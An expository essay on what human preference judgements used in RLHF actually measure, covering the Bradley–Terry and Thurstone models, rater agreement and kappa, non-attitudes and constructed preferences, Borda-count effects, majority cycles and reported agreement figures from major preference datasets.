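# What Preference Data Measure When There Is No Correct Answer

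## Preference judgements and the competing explanations of a choice

A preference judgement is one person's choice of the better of two language model outputs for the same prompt. AI developers collect many of these choices to train and rank models. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his online textbook, the researcher Nathan Lambert explains that they do this because people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one, and because nobody can write down human preferences as a formula.

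One pair of answers in MultiPref, a public dataset, responds to the prompt "Is a gold or silver necklace better for a gift?" The first answer is 356 words long and lists factors to consider, starting with style. The second is 53 words long and opens with the remark that the choice depends on personal preference. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study of why raters disagree, uses the pair as an example of disagreement over length.

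When a rater picks the longer of two answers, the dataset records only her choice, which could have several explanations. She may have found the answer more useful, as most people would. She may be someone who likes thorough answers. Its numbered list may have made it look more careful than it is. Or she may have had no view and clicked because the task required it.

### Tasks with and without a correct answer

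This ambiguity does little harm where something other than the vote can settle which output is better. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026), a paper on training with rewards, calls a task verifiable when its correctness can be measured against a definitive ground truth, as with the final answer to a maths problem or a piece of code that has to run. A program can then compute the reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, advises developers to make tasks verifiable whenever they can and to reserve learned rewards for open-ended helpfulness, which mostly can't be checked this way.

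An open-ended task has several acceptable outputs, or none that can serve as the reference answer. Summarization is a mild case, because readers can check a summary's facts against the source, but many different summaries of one text are good. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2020) used Reddit posts whose writers had supplied summaries, which served as reference answers. Raters still preferred the trained models' summaries to these references most of the time.

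Advice is harder to judge. If a prompt asks for advice on choosing a necklace but doesn't say who will wear it, two conflicting answers can each be right for somebody. With a poem, readers' responses may be the only basis for judgement. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by different models, and asks which is better. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), on training models for creative writing, acknowledges that the true order of quality among such texts is not always well defined. Collecting more judgements averages out random variation in the judges, but it cannot produce an order that does not exist. Many real prompts mix these types. If a user asks for a goldfish poem in which every sentence starts with "g", a program can check the first letters but cannot judge the rest.

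Most of the prompts in early preference data were open-ended. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) classified the prompts behind their comparison data, most of which came from OpenAI's customers. They found that 45.6% of the prompts asked for generated text, such as a story about a bear who befriends a seal, and another 11.2% asked for brainstorming. Developers can now use other methods for some of these requests. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes rubric rewards, in which a language model grades an output against a list of explicit criteria. Someone still has to choose and weight the criteria, and preference judgements are one way to do that.

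### How a vote becomes a score

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) gives a recent example of the collection procedure. Participants saw one of their own past ChatGPT queries with two responses side by side. They marked which they would rather receive on a five-step scale, from a strong preference for one response, through a tie, to a strong preference for the other. The researchers asked for an overall preference. After quality checks, they kept 821 judgements from 87 people, including 148 ties.

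Other collectors use different scales. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic had crowdworkers talk with a model and choose between two replies at every turn, on an eight-point scale with no tie. Arena, a public site that ranks models, takes votes from visitors and allows ties. Whatever the scale, developers usually reduce the answer to two labels before training, "chosen" and "rejected". Both outputs may be wrong because, as Lambert points out, "chosen" means better than the alternative on the screen.

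Raters also differ in how much freedom they have. Bai and colleagues let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" as they saw fit, so each vote reflects the rater's own idea of helpfulness. Stiennon and colleagues gave their raters detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and sent regular feedback to bring the raters' judgements into line with the researchers' own. Those votes therefore reflect a good deal of the researchers' idea of helpfulness.

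The next step turns votes into numbers, and nearly everyone takes it with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each output a single score r and makes the chance of a win depend on the difference between the two scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Two outputs with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the leader's chance to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. The formula can also be used to calculate the lead from the share of votes. If A wins 75% of the votes, its lead is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1 points.

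A reward model learns to produce such scores for outputs nobody has voted on. Stiennon and colleagues built theirs from a language model by adding a final layer that returns one number. For each judgement, training reduces the loss, −log P(chosen beats rejected). The loss is 0.31 if the model gave the rater's choice a 73% chance, and 1.31 if it gave that choice 27%. In the second case, training pushes harder to raise the chosen output's score relative to the rejected one's. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. Since only differences count, the zero point is arbitrary; Stiennon and colleagues put it at the average score of the human-written reference summaries. The textbook adds that the model does not imply that human values really are single numbers.

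The scores then serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. The language model produces an output, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted from the reward a penalty that grows as the language model drifts from its starting point, partly because a reward model's scores are unreliable for text unlike its training data. The full procedure, from votes to adjusted model, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

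Ranking models uses the same idea, but with one score per model instead of one per output. Bai and colleagues ranked successive versions of their assistant by Elo scores, the ratings used in chess, computed from crowdworkers' choices. According to Lambert, by 2026 Arena had annual revenue of about $100 million from a business built on such comparisons.

A lead of 1.1 points can come from different patterns of preference. Each rater may prefer A three times in four, or three quarters of the raters may always prefer A and the rest never do. In both cases A gets 75% of the votes, so the formula returns the same lead.

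### Reliability, validity and agreement by chance

A measurement is reliable to the extent that repeating it gives the same result, and valid to the extent that it measures what it is used to measure. A rater who always picks the longer answer is perfectly reliable. Her votes are a valid measure of length, but they are valid as a measure of helpfulness only insofar as longer answers are more helpful.

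Validity therefore depends on what someone uses the votes to claim. Ouyang and colleagues made the narrow claim that their method fitted a model to the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their raters and themselves. A claim that the model gives better advice needs evidence beyond those preferences.

Two measures of reliability are common. Inter-annotator agreement is how often different raters make the same choice on the same pair. Self-agreement is how often one rater makes the same choice on a second occasion. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants returned after three days and made the same choice in 68% of 75 repeated comparisons. Raw agreement, the percentage of matching choices, overstates reliability because two people who chose by tossing coins would match half the time.

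Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement. It is (p − c) / (1 − c), where p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each answer. Kappa is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect. If there are two options and each rater picks the left-hand output half the time, c is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. An agreement rate of 63% then gives a kappa of (0.63 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.26, and 73% gives 0.46, so the increase from 63% to 73% nearly doubles the agreement beyond chance.

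When choices are very lopsided, kappa can mislead in the other direction. *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for how models use what they remember about a user, had two annotators check 200 pairs of test items. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199. Raw agreement and chance agreement were both 99.5%, so kappa was 0. This was because the annotators' answers had almost no variation, not because the annotators had failed. Votes on outputs rarely have this problem if the software randomizes which output appears on the left.

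### What might lie behind the choice

Much of the early work on RLHF treats a rater's choice as a measurement of quality. It assumes that each output has a quality that is the same for all raters, the latent target, and that choices measure it with some error because raters skim, misread a sentence or hit the wrong key. Averaging over more raters then brings the estimate closer to the true quality. Stiennon and colleagues took this view of summaries and monitored agreement to check that the preferences reflected "a real quality difference". Raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The 77% figure is weaker evidence of a shared quality than it looks, because the researchers had trained the raters to agree with them. It shows that people can learn a common standard, but not whether they had one beforehand. The 73% figure has a similar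 limitation, since colleagues on one project are hardly independent raters.

Zhang and colleagues defend a different account, rater idiosyncrasy, in which part of a choice comes from the rater's stable tastes or values. One rater may want detail while another wants brevity, or they may prefer different versions of a recipe for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky". Neither rater is mistaken, so averaging their votes does not correct an error. Zhang and colleagues reached this conclusion by reading pairs on which raters had disagreed and assigning causes to the disagreement. This makes taste a plausible explanation, but showing that it is stable would require asking the same raters again.

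A presentation effect occurs when length, formatting, tone, order, medium or question format changes the choice while the substance stays the same. Lambert lists length, formatting, flattery and the opening words of an answer among the known biases in preference data, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that raters may reward confidence in a wrong answer. Stiennon and colleagues estimated that differences in length accounted for about a third of the gap between their largest feedback-trained model and its conventionally trained counterpart. They also noted that the right length is part of what makes a good summary, so not every effect of length is an error. The long answer in the necklace pair has both more words and more content, so a vote for it does not show which of the two the rater preferred.

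These accounts all assume that the rater has a preference, or at least a perception, that the vote reflects. Two older lines of research cast doubt on that assumption. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse used surveys that asked the same Americans the same policy questions about every two years. On a typical question, only about thirteen people in twenty took the same side in two consecutive surveys, compared with the ten expected by chance. Converse considered whether people held unusual beliefs that were meaningful to them, but he argued that such beliefs should be stable over time, and the answers were not.

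He proposed instead that some people have fixed opinions and the rest answer at random. This model fitted the data almost perfectly for one question, on the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing and electrical power, and somewhat less well for the others. If a share s of people have fixed opinions and the rest choose a side by coin toss, the share who take the same side both times is s + (1 − s)/2. A share of thirteen in twenty implies that s is 30%.

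Critics could blame inconsistent answers on badly worded questions. Converse replied that people with a prior concern about an issue answered the same questions much more consistently, so reliability cannot depend on the question alone. According to the biographical article *Philip Converse*, he called these unstable views "non-attitudes" in a 1970 essay. In preference data, a non-attitude is an answer that someone without a preference gives because the task requires one.

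The second line comes from psychology, where Paul Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) reviewed experiments in which people's preferences changed with the method of asking. In one, players at a Las Vegas casino chose between two bets, each worth 9 chips on average. The first offered an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The second offered a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Players chose the two about equally often, but 87% of those who chose the first then set a higher selling price on the second.

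Slovic's explanation for preference reversals is that naming a price draws attention to the amounts to be won, because a price is itself an amount of money, while choosing draws more attention to the odds. Economists tried to eliminate the reversals with higher stakes and better controls, but succeeded only in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. A constructed preference is one that a person forms while making the judgement, from whatever considerations are salient at the time. Unlike a non-attitude, it is based on reasons, but a different way of asking may bring up different reasons.

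Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply both ideas to preference data in *Position*. Their example of a non-attitude is a person who rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Their example of a constructed preference is a person who gave 87 and then 54 to the same neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model. The reply can look balanced or evasive, and the rating probably depended on which came to mind. They acknowledge that the categories overlap, and that raters who compare two concrete outputs of clearly different quality probably have stable preferences. This limits the comparison with Converse's respondents, who answered abstract policy questions years apart, while a rater has both texts in front of her.

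Some would argue that instability is harmless because a person who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, which a model can learn. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for many constructed preferences. They reject it when there is no preference to estimate, and when choices vary with wording or order, because a model should not learn those effects.

The explanations predict different results when someone repeats the judgement with one thing changed.

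| Explanation | A second rater, same pair | The same rater, second occasion | The same rater, changed layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent target plus error | Usually agrees, more so when the gap in quality is large | Repeats the choice about as often as a second rater would agree with it | No change beyond ordinary error |
| Rater idiosyncrasy | Often disagrees if tastes differ | Repeats the choice more often than a second rater would agree with it | No change, unless the taste is for a layout |
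| Presentation effect | Tends to agree while both see the same layout | Tends to repeat the choice while the layout stays the same | The choice moves with the layout |
| No settled preference: non-attitude | Agrees at chance level | Repeats the choice at chance level | Random again, with no consistent direction |
| No settled preference: constructed | Agrees if the same considerations come to mind | Repeats the choice if the same considerations come to mind | May change, if the layout makes other considerations salient |

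Researchers most often report agreement between raters, but this figure is poor at distinguishing these explanations. Two raters will agree 73% of the time if every pair has a better output and each rater independently picks it 84% of the time, since 0.84² + 0.16² is 0.73. They will also agree that often if 84% of raters always want the longer answer and 16% always want the shorter, or if everybody recognises the better output in 46% of pairs and guesses in the other 54%. A second round of judgements on the same pairs would identify the raters with fixed tastes, because they would repeat every choice, while the others would repeat 73% of theirs. It would not show whether the majority liked the longer answers for their content or for their numbered lists, and researchers would have to remove the lists to find out.

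A single vote can also have several of these causes at once. The rater who picked the long necklace answer may see, as anyone would, that it covers more ground. She may also like detail more than most people do, and take the numbered list as a sign of care. If the convenience of a short answer roughly balances these advantages, her vote may depend on which consideration she happens to think of last. The dispute is therefore mostly about how much each cause contributes, which should vary with the pair. Shared quality decides the vote when one output is plainly worse, while taste, layout and chance have more influence when the two are close. Close pairs are probably common, because developers prefer to collect judgements on outputs from the model they are currently training, and two attempts by one model tend to resemble each other.

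## What the mathematics says a preference score can represent

Developers can fit the Bradley–Terry model to any set of votes, no matter how raters decided. The resulting scores measure quality only if raters behave as the model assumes. The easiest way to see those assumptions is to derive the formula from them.

### Quality plus random error

The American psychologist Louis Thurstone published the idea in 1927. An output's latent target, q, is the quality that all raters share. A rater perceives output A as q_A + e_A and output B as q_B + e_B, where e_A and e_B are random errors, and picks whichever seems better. She therefore picks A whenever e_B − e_A is less than q_A − q_B.

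In the simplest version of Thurstone's model, the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The difference between two such errors has a standard deviation of √2, so

P(A beats B) = Φ((q_A − q_B) / √2)

where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. A lead of one point gives A a 76% chance of winning.

The Bradley–Terry formula comes from the same account if the errors instead follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve for which P(e < x) = exp(−exp(−x)). Let d = q_A − q_B. If the error on A is x, A wins when the error on B is below x + d, which has probability exp(−exp(−x − d)). The overall chance that A wins is the average of this probability over all values of x, weighted by their density, exp(−x) · exp(−exp(−x)). Substituting t = exp(−x) turns this average into the integral of exp(−t(1 + exp(−d)))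 for t from zero to infinity, which equals 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), the Bradley–Terry formula.

On a common scale the two curves never differ by more than about one percentage point, so the choice between them hardly matters. The assumptions they share are much more important. The first is that all raters perceive the same quality and differ only by random error, so if two raters disagree, either might choose differently a minute later. The second is that the errors are equally large for every output, which leaves no room for an output that some people love and others hate. The third is that every judgement has new errors, so a rater who sees a pair again is no more likely to repeat her own choice than to match a stranger's.

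The score is measured in units of the size of the raters' errors. If output A leads output B by two points, A wins 88% of the time. If the raters become careless and their errors double in size, A wins 73% of the time and its fitted lead falls to one point, although neither output has changed. A small lead can therefore mean that the outputs are close or that the raters were careless.

Another limit is that scores are comparable only between outputs connected by a chain of similar comparisons, as *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning the strength of preferences, points out. Raters only compare answers to the same prompt, so if a reward model gives a poem 2.1 and a recipe 1.4, the difference may not be based on any vote.

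### What one vote per rater cannot reveal

Suppose each rater votes once on a pair, and 60% choose A. Very different populations could produce this result.

| Population | Two raters agree | One rater repeats her choice | Would choose "no preference" if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical raters: each picks A with probability 0.6 | 52% | 52% | 0% |
| Two camps: 60% always pick A and 40% always pick B | 52% | 100% | 0% |
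| Mostly undecided: 20% always pick A and 80% toss a coin | 52% | 60% | 80% |

Two raters agree 52% of the time in every row, since 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. Only the identical raters fit the account from which the Bradley–Terry model is derived.

In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove a general version of this. Anonymous votes without a tie option determine only how far raters lean towards A on average. When 60% vote for A, the share of votes that reflect no preference could be anything from 0 to 80%, and collecting more votes of the same kind would not narrow that range.

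It would help to have the same raters judge the pair again and to give them a "no preference" button. With repeat judgements, researchers can subtract the rate at which raters contradict themselves from the rate at which they contradict each other. The difference is zero for the identical raters, 48 percentage points for the two camps and 8 points for the mostly undecided population. Saravanan and colleagues show that it always equals half the variance between raters' average answers, counting A as +1 and B as −1. The button supplies the last column of the table. Researchers need both changes because they cannot tell from repeat judgements how many answers were guesses, or from the button whether the remaining disagreement is stable.

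The subtraction assumes that raters judge the second time independently of their first answer. A rater who remembers her first answer and repeats it will appear to have a stable preference.

Showing raters a wider range of pairs does not solve the problem if each person still votes only once. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) prove this in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*. Suppose that half the raters like long answers and the other half dislike them equally strongly. If the first half picks an output with probability p, the second half picks it with probability 1 − p, so each output in a pair gets 50% of the vote overall. Raters who chose by tossing a coin would produce the same pattern of votes. Real groups are rarely exact opposites, so the proof shows only that votes can hide the types of rater.

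Offering three outputs at once can separate these cases. Given a short, a medium and a long answer, the two camps pick the medium one less than a third of the time, while people who choose at random pick it exactly a third. Chidambaram and colleagues use a theorem from econometrics to show that one three-way choice per person is enough to recover the whole distribution of tastes, provided there are very many people, the outputs vary enough, and errors follow the Bradley–Terry model. Many two-way choices from each person would also work, but the number required grows with the number of features in the reward model.

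The practical gain from three-way choices may be modest. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated raters, including two groups with opposite personalities, and trained several models at once to find the groups. With two-way choices, the best model for each of the opposite groups predicted 51.5% of one group's choices and 55% of the other's. With three-way choices, the figure was 58.4% for both. When the researchers supplied the true groups and plenty of data, accuracy was about 76%.

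Thurstone's model has a similar limit when errors can be correlated. They will be correlated if people who especially like one detailed answer also especially like another. A one-point lead with independent errors and a half-point lead with a correlation of 0.75 both give a win rate of 76%. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that two-way comparisons cannot tell such cases apart and that best-of-three choices can.

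Economists have long faced the same problem in studying consumers. Sher, Fox and colleagues (2011), in *Partial Identification of Heterogeneity in Preference Orderings Over Discrete Choices*, found that even choices from many menus only partly determine how preferences vary in a population. Liang (2016), in *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data*, is more optimistic about distinguishing mistakes from multiple preferences, but her method assumes that the number of preferences is small.

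### The score as a Borda count

If raters do differ in lasting ways, the Bradley–Terry model still returns a score for each output. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term hidden context for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the data, such as who the rater was, what day it was or which instructions she had. They proved that even with hidden context, given unlimited votes spread evenly over all pairs of outputs, the fitted scores rank the outputs by their average chance of beating the others. This average is called the Borda count, after an old voting rule.

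The fit is best when the model predicts, for each output, the same number of wins that raters gave it. Predicted wins rise with the score, so an output with more actual wins must have a higher score.

Suppose raters compare three answers to the question of whether gold or silver makes a better gift. Answer a recommends gold, b weighs up both metals, and c is a careless version of b. Of the raters, 55% want a recommendation and rank the answers a > b > c. The other 45% dislike being told what to buy and rank them b > c > a. Answer a gets 55% of the vote against each of the others, so its win rates add up to 1.10. Answer b gets 45% against a and 100% against c, for a total of 1.45. Answer c gets 45% against a and nothing against b, for a total of 0.45. The Bradley–Terry model therefore puts b first, although 55% of raters rank a above both other answers.

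| Pair | Actual vote | Prediction from the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| a against b | 55% for a | 37% for a |
| a against c | 55% for a | 73% for a |
| b against c | 100% for b | 82% for b |

Each prediction is wrong by 18 percentage points, but the errors cancel out in each output's total. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, 2026) describes the fit for any source of votes. Training finds the table of win rates that is closest to the real one among those a single score per output could produce. Closeness here means Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions. The closest table can still show the wrong output winning.

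If c is removed, a beats b by 55 to 45, even though no rater has changed her mind. Answer c mattered because 45% of raters placed it between b and a, and the Borda count treats that gap as evidence that they strongly prefer b to a. Adding more careless copies of b would increase b's advantage. A score therefore depends on which alternatives are in the sample, and in preference data these come from whatever model the developer was using at the time. If a newer model stops writing answers like c, the order of a and b can reverse.

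Real reward models don't meet the theorem's conditions exactly. They usually train on one pair or a few for each prompt and generalise from similar outputs elsewhere, so the Borda count is better read as what training tends towards than as a precise prediction. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on the chosen and rejected outputs without a separate reward model, but *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that DPO's results also follow the Borda count.

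Borda counts also give raters a reason to vote insincerely. If the 55% who favour a pretended to like b least, the totals would be 1.10 for a, 1.00 for c and 0.90 for b, and a would win. Paid raters have little motive to do this, but visitors to a public ranking site might.

Votes also don't measure how much each person stands to gain or lose. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions assistant that learns from its customers whether to mention Pell Grants, a form of US aid for low-income students. Suppose 80% of the customers have high incomes and find the information a slight nuisance, so they lose 1 unit of benefit each. If the low-income 20% gain 10 units each, mentioning the grants produces an average gain of 1.2 units. If they gain only 2 units each, it produces an average loss of 0.4. The vote is 80 to 20 against mentioning the grants in both cases. Siththaranjan and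 colleagues prove that no method can always rank options correctly by average benefit from comparisons alone, however many comparisons it has.

They also showed an effect of hidden context in real data, using the comparisons that Bai and colleagues collected at Anthropic. Raters had picked the more helpful reply in half of these and the less harmful one in the other half, but a reward model trained on the mixture does not receive that information. They tested several reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons scored the harmful answer above the safe one in 4% of cases. The figure was 25% for a model trained on the mixture and 52% for one trained only on the helpfulness comparisons. The hidden context here was the instruction to raters, which a developer can easily record.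 Stable differences in taste are harder to record, because nobody knows in advance which ones matter.

### Majorities that go in circles

The majority in the necklace example has a consistent order, but with three equal groups it may not. Suppose one third of raters rank the outputs a > b > c, another third b > c > a, and the last third c > a > b. Two thirds of raters then prefer a to b, two thirds prefer b to c, and two thirds prefer c to a. This is Condorcet's paradox, in which each rater has a consistent order but the majority does not. No set of scores can put a above b, b above c and c above a. The Borda counts are equal, so the Bradley–Terry model gives all three outputs the same score and predicts an even split on every pair. Anyone who looked only at the scores would conclude that raters have no preference, although every pair has a two-to-one winner.

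Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, assuming no ties, scores can match the majority on every pair of outputs if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle, such as majorities preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. They also argue that cycles are common. When they divided a population at random among the six possible rankings of three outputs, about 6% of the divisions produced a cycle. The probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of outputs grows.

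The result for many outputs is a good reason to distrust small panels, but it does not show that human preferences are circular. Liu and colleagues assume that each rater draws a ranking at random from what they call a Luce model, in which every output has a weight and heavier outputs tend to come earlier. Under that model, the chance that a random rater prefers one output to another is exactly the Bradley–Terry probability. The population therefore has no cycles, but they appear by chance in the majority votes of a panel of fixed size once there are many outputs of similar weight. A cycle also need not affect the top of the ranking, because one output may still beat all the rest.

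Preferences that contain no cycle can still fail a stricter test, called strong stochastic transitivity. It requires that if A beats B at least half the time, and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. If the rates are 60% and 70%, A must beat C at least 70% of the time. (The more specific Bradley–Terry model predicts 78%.) Every model with one score per output and independent, identically distributed errors satisfies this condition, so a clear failure rules out all of them. The necklace example fails because a beats b 55% of the time and b beats c 100% of the time, but a beats c only 55% of the time.

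Failing the test does not identify the cause, because groups with different tastes can fail it, but so can one person who is torn between a and b yet always prefers b to its careless copy. A group can also pass despite disagreeing. Two equal camps with exactly opposite tastes split every pair 50 to 50, which satisfies the condition.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, ran the test on seven language models. Each model repeatedly compared every pair within four sets: 50 jokes, 50 potential victims of a runaway car, 50 US cities by population and 50 isotopes by half-life. The researchers varied the wording and showed each pair in both orders. They then estimated how many violations sampling error would produce if the choices came from a single ordering. Nearly all combinations of model and task produced significantly more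 violations than this, and the result held when the researchers kept the wording and order fixed. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

The violations also occurred on city populations, a task that has correct answers. Denver is the 19th largest US city, but some of the orderings that the researchers inferred from DeepSeek-R1 14B's choices put it third, and the dominant one put it 41st. Intransitive choices can therefore come from inconsistent errors about particular items as well as from a mixture of values.

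Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture of several Bradley–Terry models to human votes on the car dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an online experiment. One component, with 59% of the weight, gives higher scores to protecting children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, does so for doctors and executives, and the remaining 15% has no clear interpretation. The mixture assigns components to single comparisons rather than to people, so the 26% weight does not mean that 26% of people hold the second view. The researchers have not validated the components independently, and the proof by Chidambaram and colleagues gives reason for caution about identifying types of rater from votes like these.

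There is evidence of intransitive human preferences outside the study of language model outputs. Researchers in this field usually cite the psychologist Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) for individuals, and Liu and colleagues cite a cycle in real-world data that Peter Kurrild-Klitgaard reported in 2001. A proper test on language model outputs would need many people to judge all three pairs among three answers to the same prompt, and preference datasets rarely contain such judgments. Researchers therefore don't yet know how often people's votes on outputs violate transitivity.

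### Models that allow cycles

A model can represent cycles if it gives each output more than one number. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a general preference model that does this. The smallest version gives each output two numbers, x and y, and the log-odds that A beats B are x_A·y_B − y_A·x_B. If y is 1 for every output, this reduces to x_A − x_B, which is the Bradley–Terry model. If the points (x, y) for three outputs are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, each output beats the next about 70% of the time. With enough numbers per output, the model can reproduce any table of win rates. On a dataset that the researchers built to contain cycles, it was almost perfectly accurate, while the Bradley–Terry model did no better than chance.

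Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that, with lists of any fixed length, the general model cannot always represent an output that beats every member of a cycle. Their own model adds an ordinary score to a cyclic part. It slightly improved accuracy on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models (by 1.23% for one small base model). The small gain suggests that cycles are not the main weakness of current reward models, but RewardBench 2 marks particular answers as correct, which leaves little room for cycles.

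When majority preferences form a cycle, there may be no best output. Liu and colleagues therefore favour Nash learning, which trains a language model so that its outputs are preferred to any rival model's at least half the time. With the three equal groups, such a model would give a, b and c a third of the time each.

None of these models explains why raters voted as they did. A 60 to 40 split could come from identical raters, two camps or a mostly undecided population, and assigning more numbers to each output doesn't show which.

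### The case for a single score

A single score can still be a useful summary when raters differ. Suppose each rater's opinion of an output is the average opinion plus a personal deviation, and that the deviations are independent and follow the same distribution for every output. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the fitted scores then rank the outputs by their average value to raters. This holds whether the deviations are passing errors or lasting tastes.

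That condition is most doubtful when people's tastes depend on recognisable features. Someone who likes detail will like every detailed answer more than the average person does, so her deviations from the average are not independent. The ranking may still hold, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

The Borda count also has advantages. In the necklace example it chose b, which no rater ranked last, over an answer that 45% of raters liked least. It also gives less weight to extreme preferences than an average of benefits would. This hurts the low-income students in the Pell Grant example, but Siththaranjan and colleagues note that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous". When one output is plainly worse, nearly everyone votes the same way, so all these methods give the same result.

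Whether a single score is enough depends on what the developer does with it. If raters are identical, the developer can identify the better output more reliably by collecting more votes. If they form two camps, it may be better to give each camp the kind of answer it wants. If most are undecided, the developer could ask users what they need, or accept either output. Saravanan and colleagues simulated this decision with pairs of outputs whose vote shares were the same in all three situations. A rule that used 512 anonymous votes per pair did little better than guessing which action was right. The rule became reliable only when they added both repeat judgements by the same raters and answers from raters who were free to abstain.

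## Many people judging the same pair

Few preference datasets include repeat judgements by the same rater. More often, several people each judge the same pair once. Their votes show how much people disagree and on which kinds of pair, but the votes alone do not show why.

### Early agreement figures

In one of the first projects to fine-tune language models on human preferences, Ziegler and colleagues had people pick the best of four outputs. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time, but agreed with their paid raters only 38% or 46% of the time, depending on the task. Random choices would have agreed 25% of the time.

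Stiennon and colleagues tried to close this gap by training their raters, and they fired the worst performers. Their main agreement figures, 77% between raters and researchers and 73% among researchers, come from pairs of summaries written by one small model. The figures exclude every comparison on which either person expressed indifference. This probably raised them, since people are most often indifferent when two outputs are close.

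Agreement also depended on how hard the pair was to judge. Researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, which were between two summaries from the same RLHF-trained model, and about 80% of the time on the easiest, which were between a model's summary and the human-written reference. They agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed with one another.

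Ouyang and colleagues used a much wider range of prompts. The raters who produced their training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a separate group from the same vendors agreed 77.3% of the time. Only the first group had passed a screening test for sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups and skill at spotting harmful outputs. The unscreened group agreed more often, but raters who agree more are not necessarily better raters. Ouyang and colleagues reported both figures without stating a rule for ties.

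Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found that crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time, which they called poor. People often mistakenly cite this number as the agreement between crowdworkers. Bai and colleagues had chosen their workers for the quality of their writing and had not filtered them by agreement. Their dataset contains no ties and leaves out votes that expressed the weakest available preference.

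| Source | People compared | Raw agreement | Kappa, if chance agreement is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Raters with researchers | 77% | 0.54 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Researchers with each other | 73% | 0.46 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Raters with each other, training data | 72% | 0.44 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Screened raters with each other | 72.6% | 0.45 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Unscreened raters with each other | 77.3% | 0.55 |
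| Bai and colleagues | Crowdworkers with researchers | 63% | 0.26 |

The rows differ in task, training, pairs and treatment of ties, so the table can't show that people agree more about summaries than about conversations.

Stiennon and colleagues found that agreement with researchers rose from 72% to 77% when they used the majority choice of three raters instead of one rater's choice. This increase helps explain why raters disagree. If everyone recognised the better summary in 44% of pairs and guessed in the rest, agreement would have stayed at 72%, because the majority of three guesses is still a guess. If raters and researchers instead each picked the better summary 83% of the time, with independent errors, agreement would have risen from 72% to 78%, which is close to the actual result. On many of the pairs that divided them, raters must therefore have been more likely to choose one summary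 than the other. They need not have favoured the better summary, because a widespread taste for longer summaries would have the same effect.

### Ten causes of disagreement

The most detailed study of disagreement is by Zhang and colleagues, who obtained the individual votes behind two datasets previously public only in aggregated form. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, each judged by four people, who chose either output or a tie and marked each preference as slight or significant. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, each judged by three to five people, who scored the helpfulness of both outputs from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues converted these scores into preferences, treating equal scores as a tie, a one-point difference as a slight preference, and a larger difference as a significant preference.

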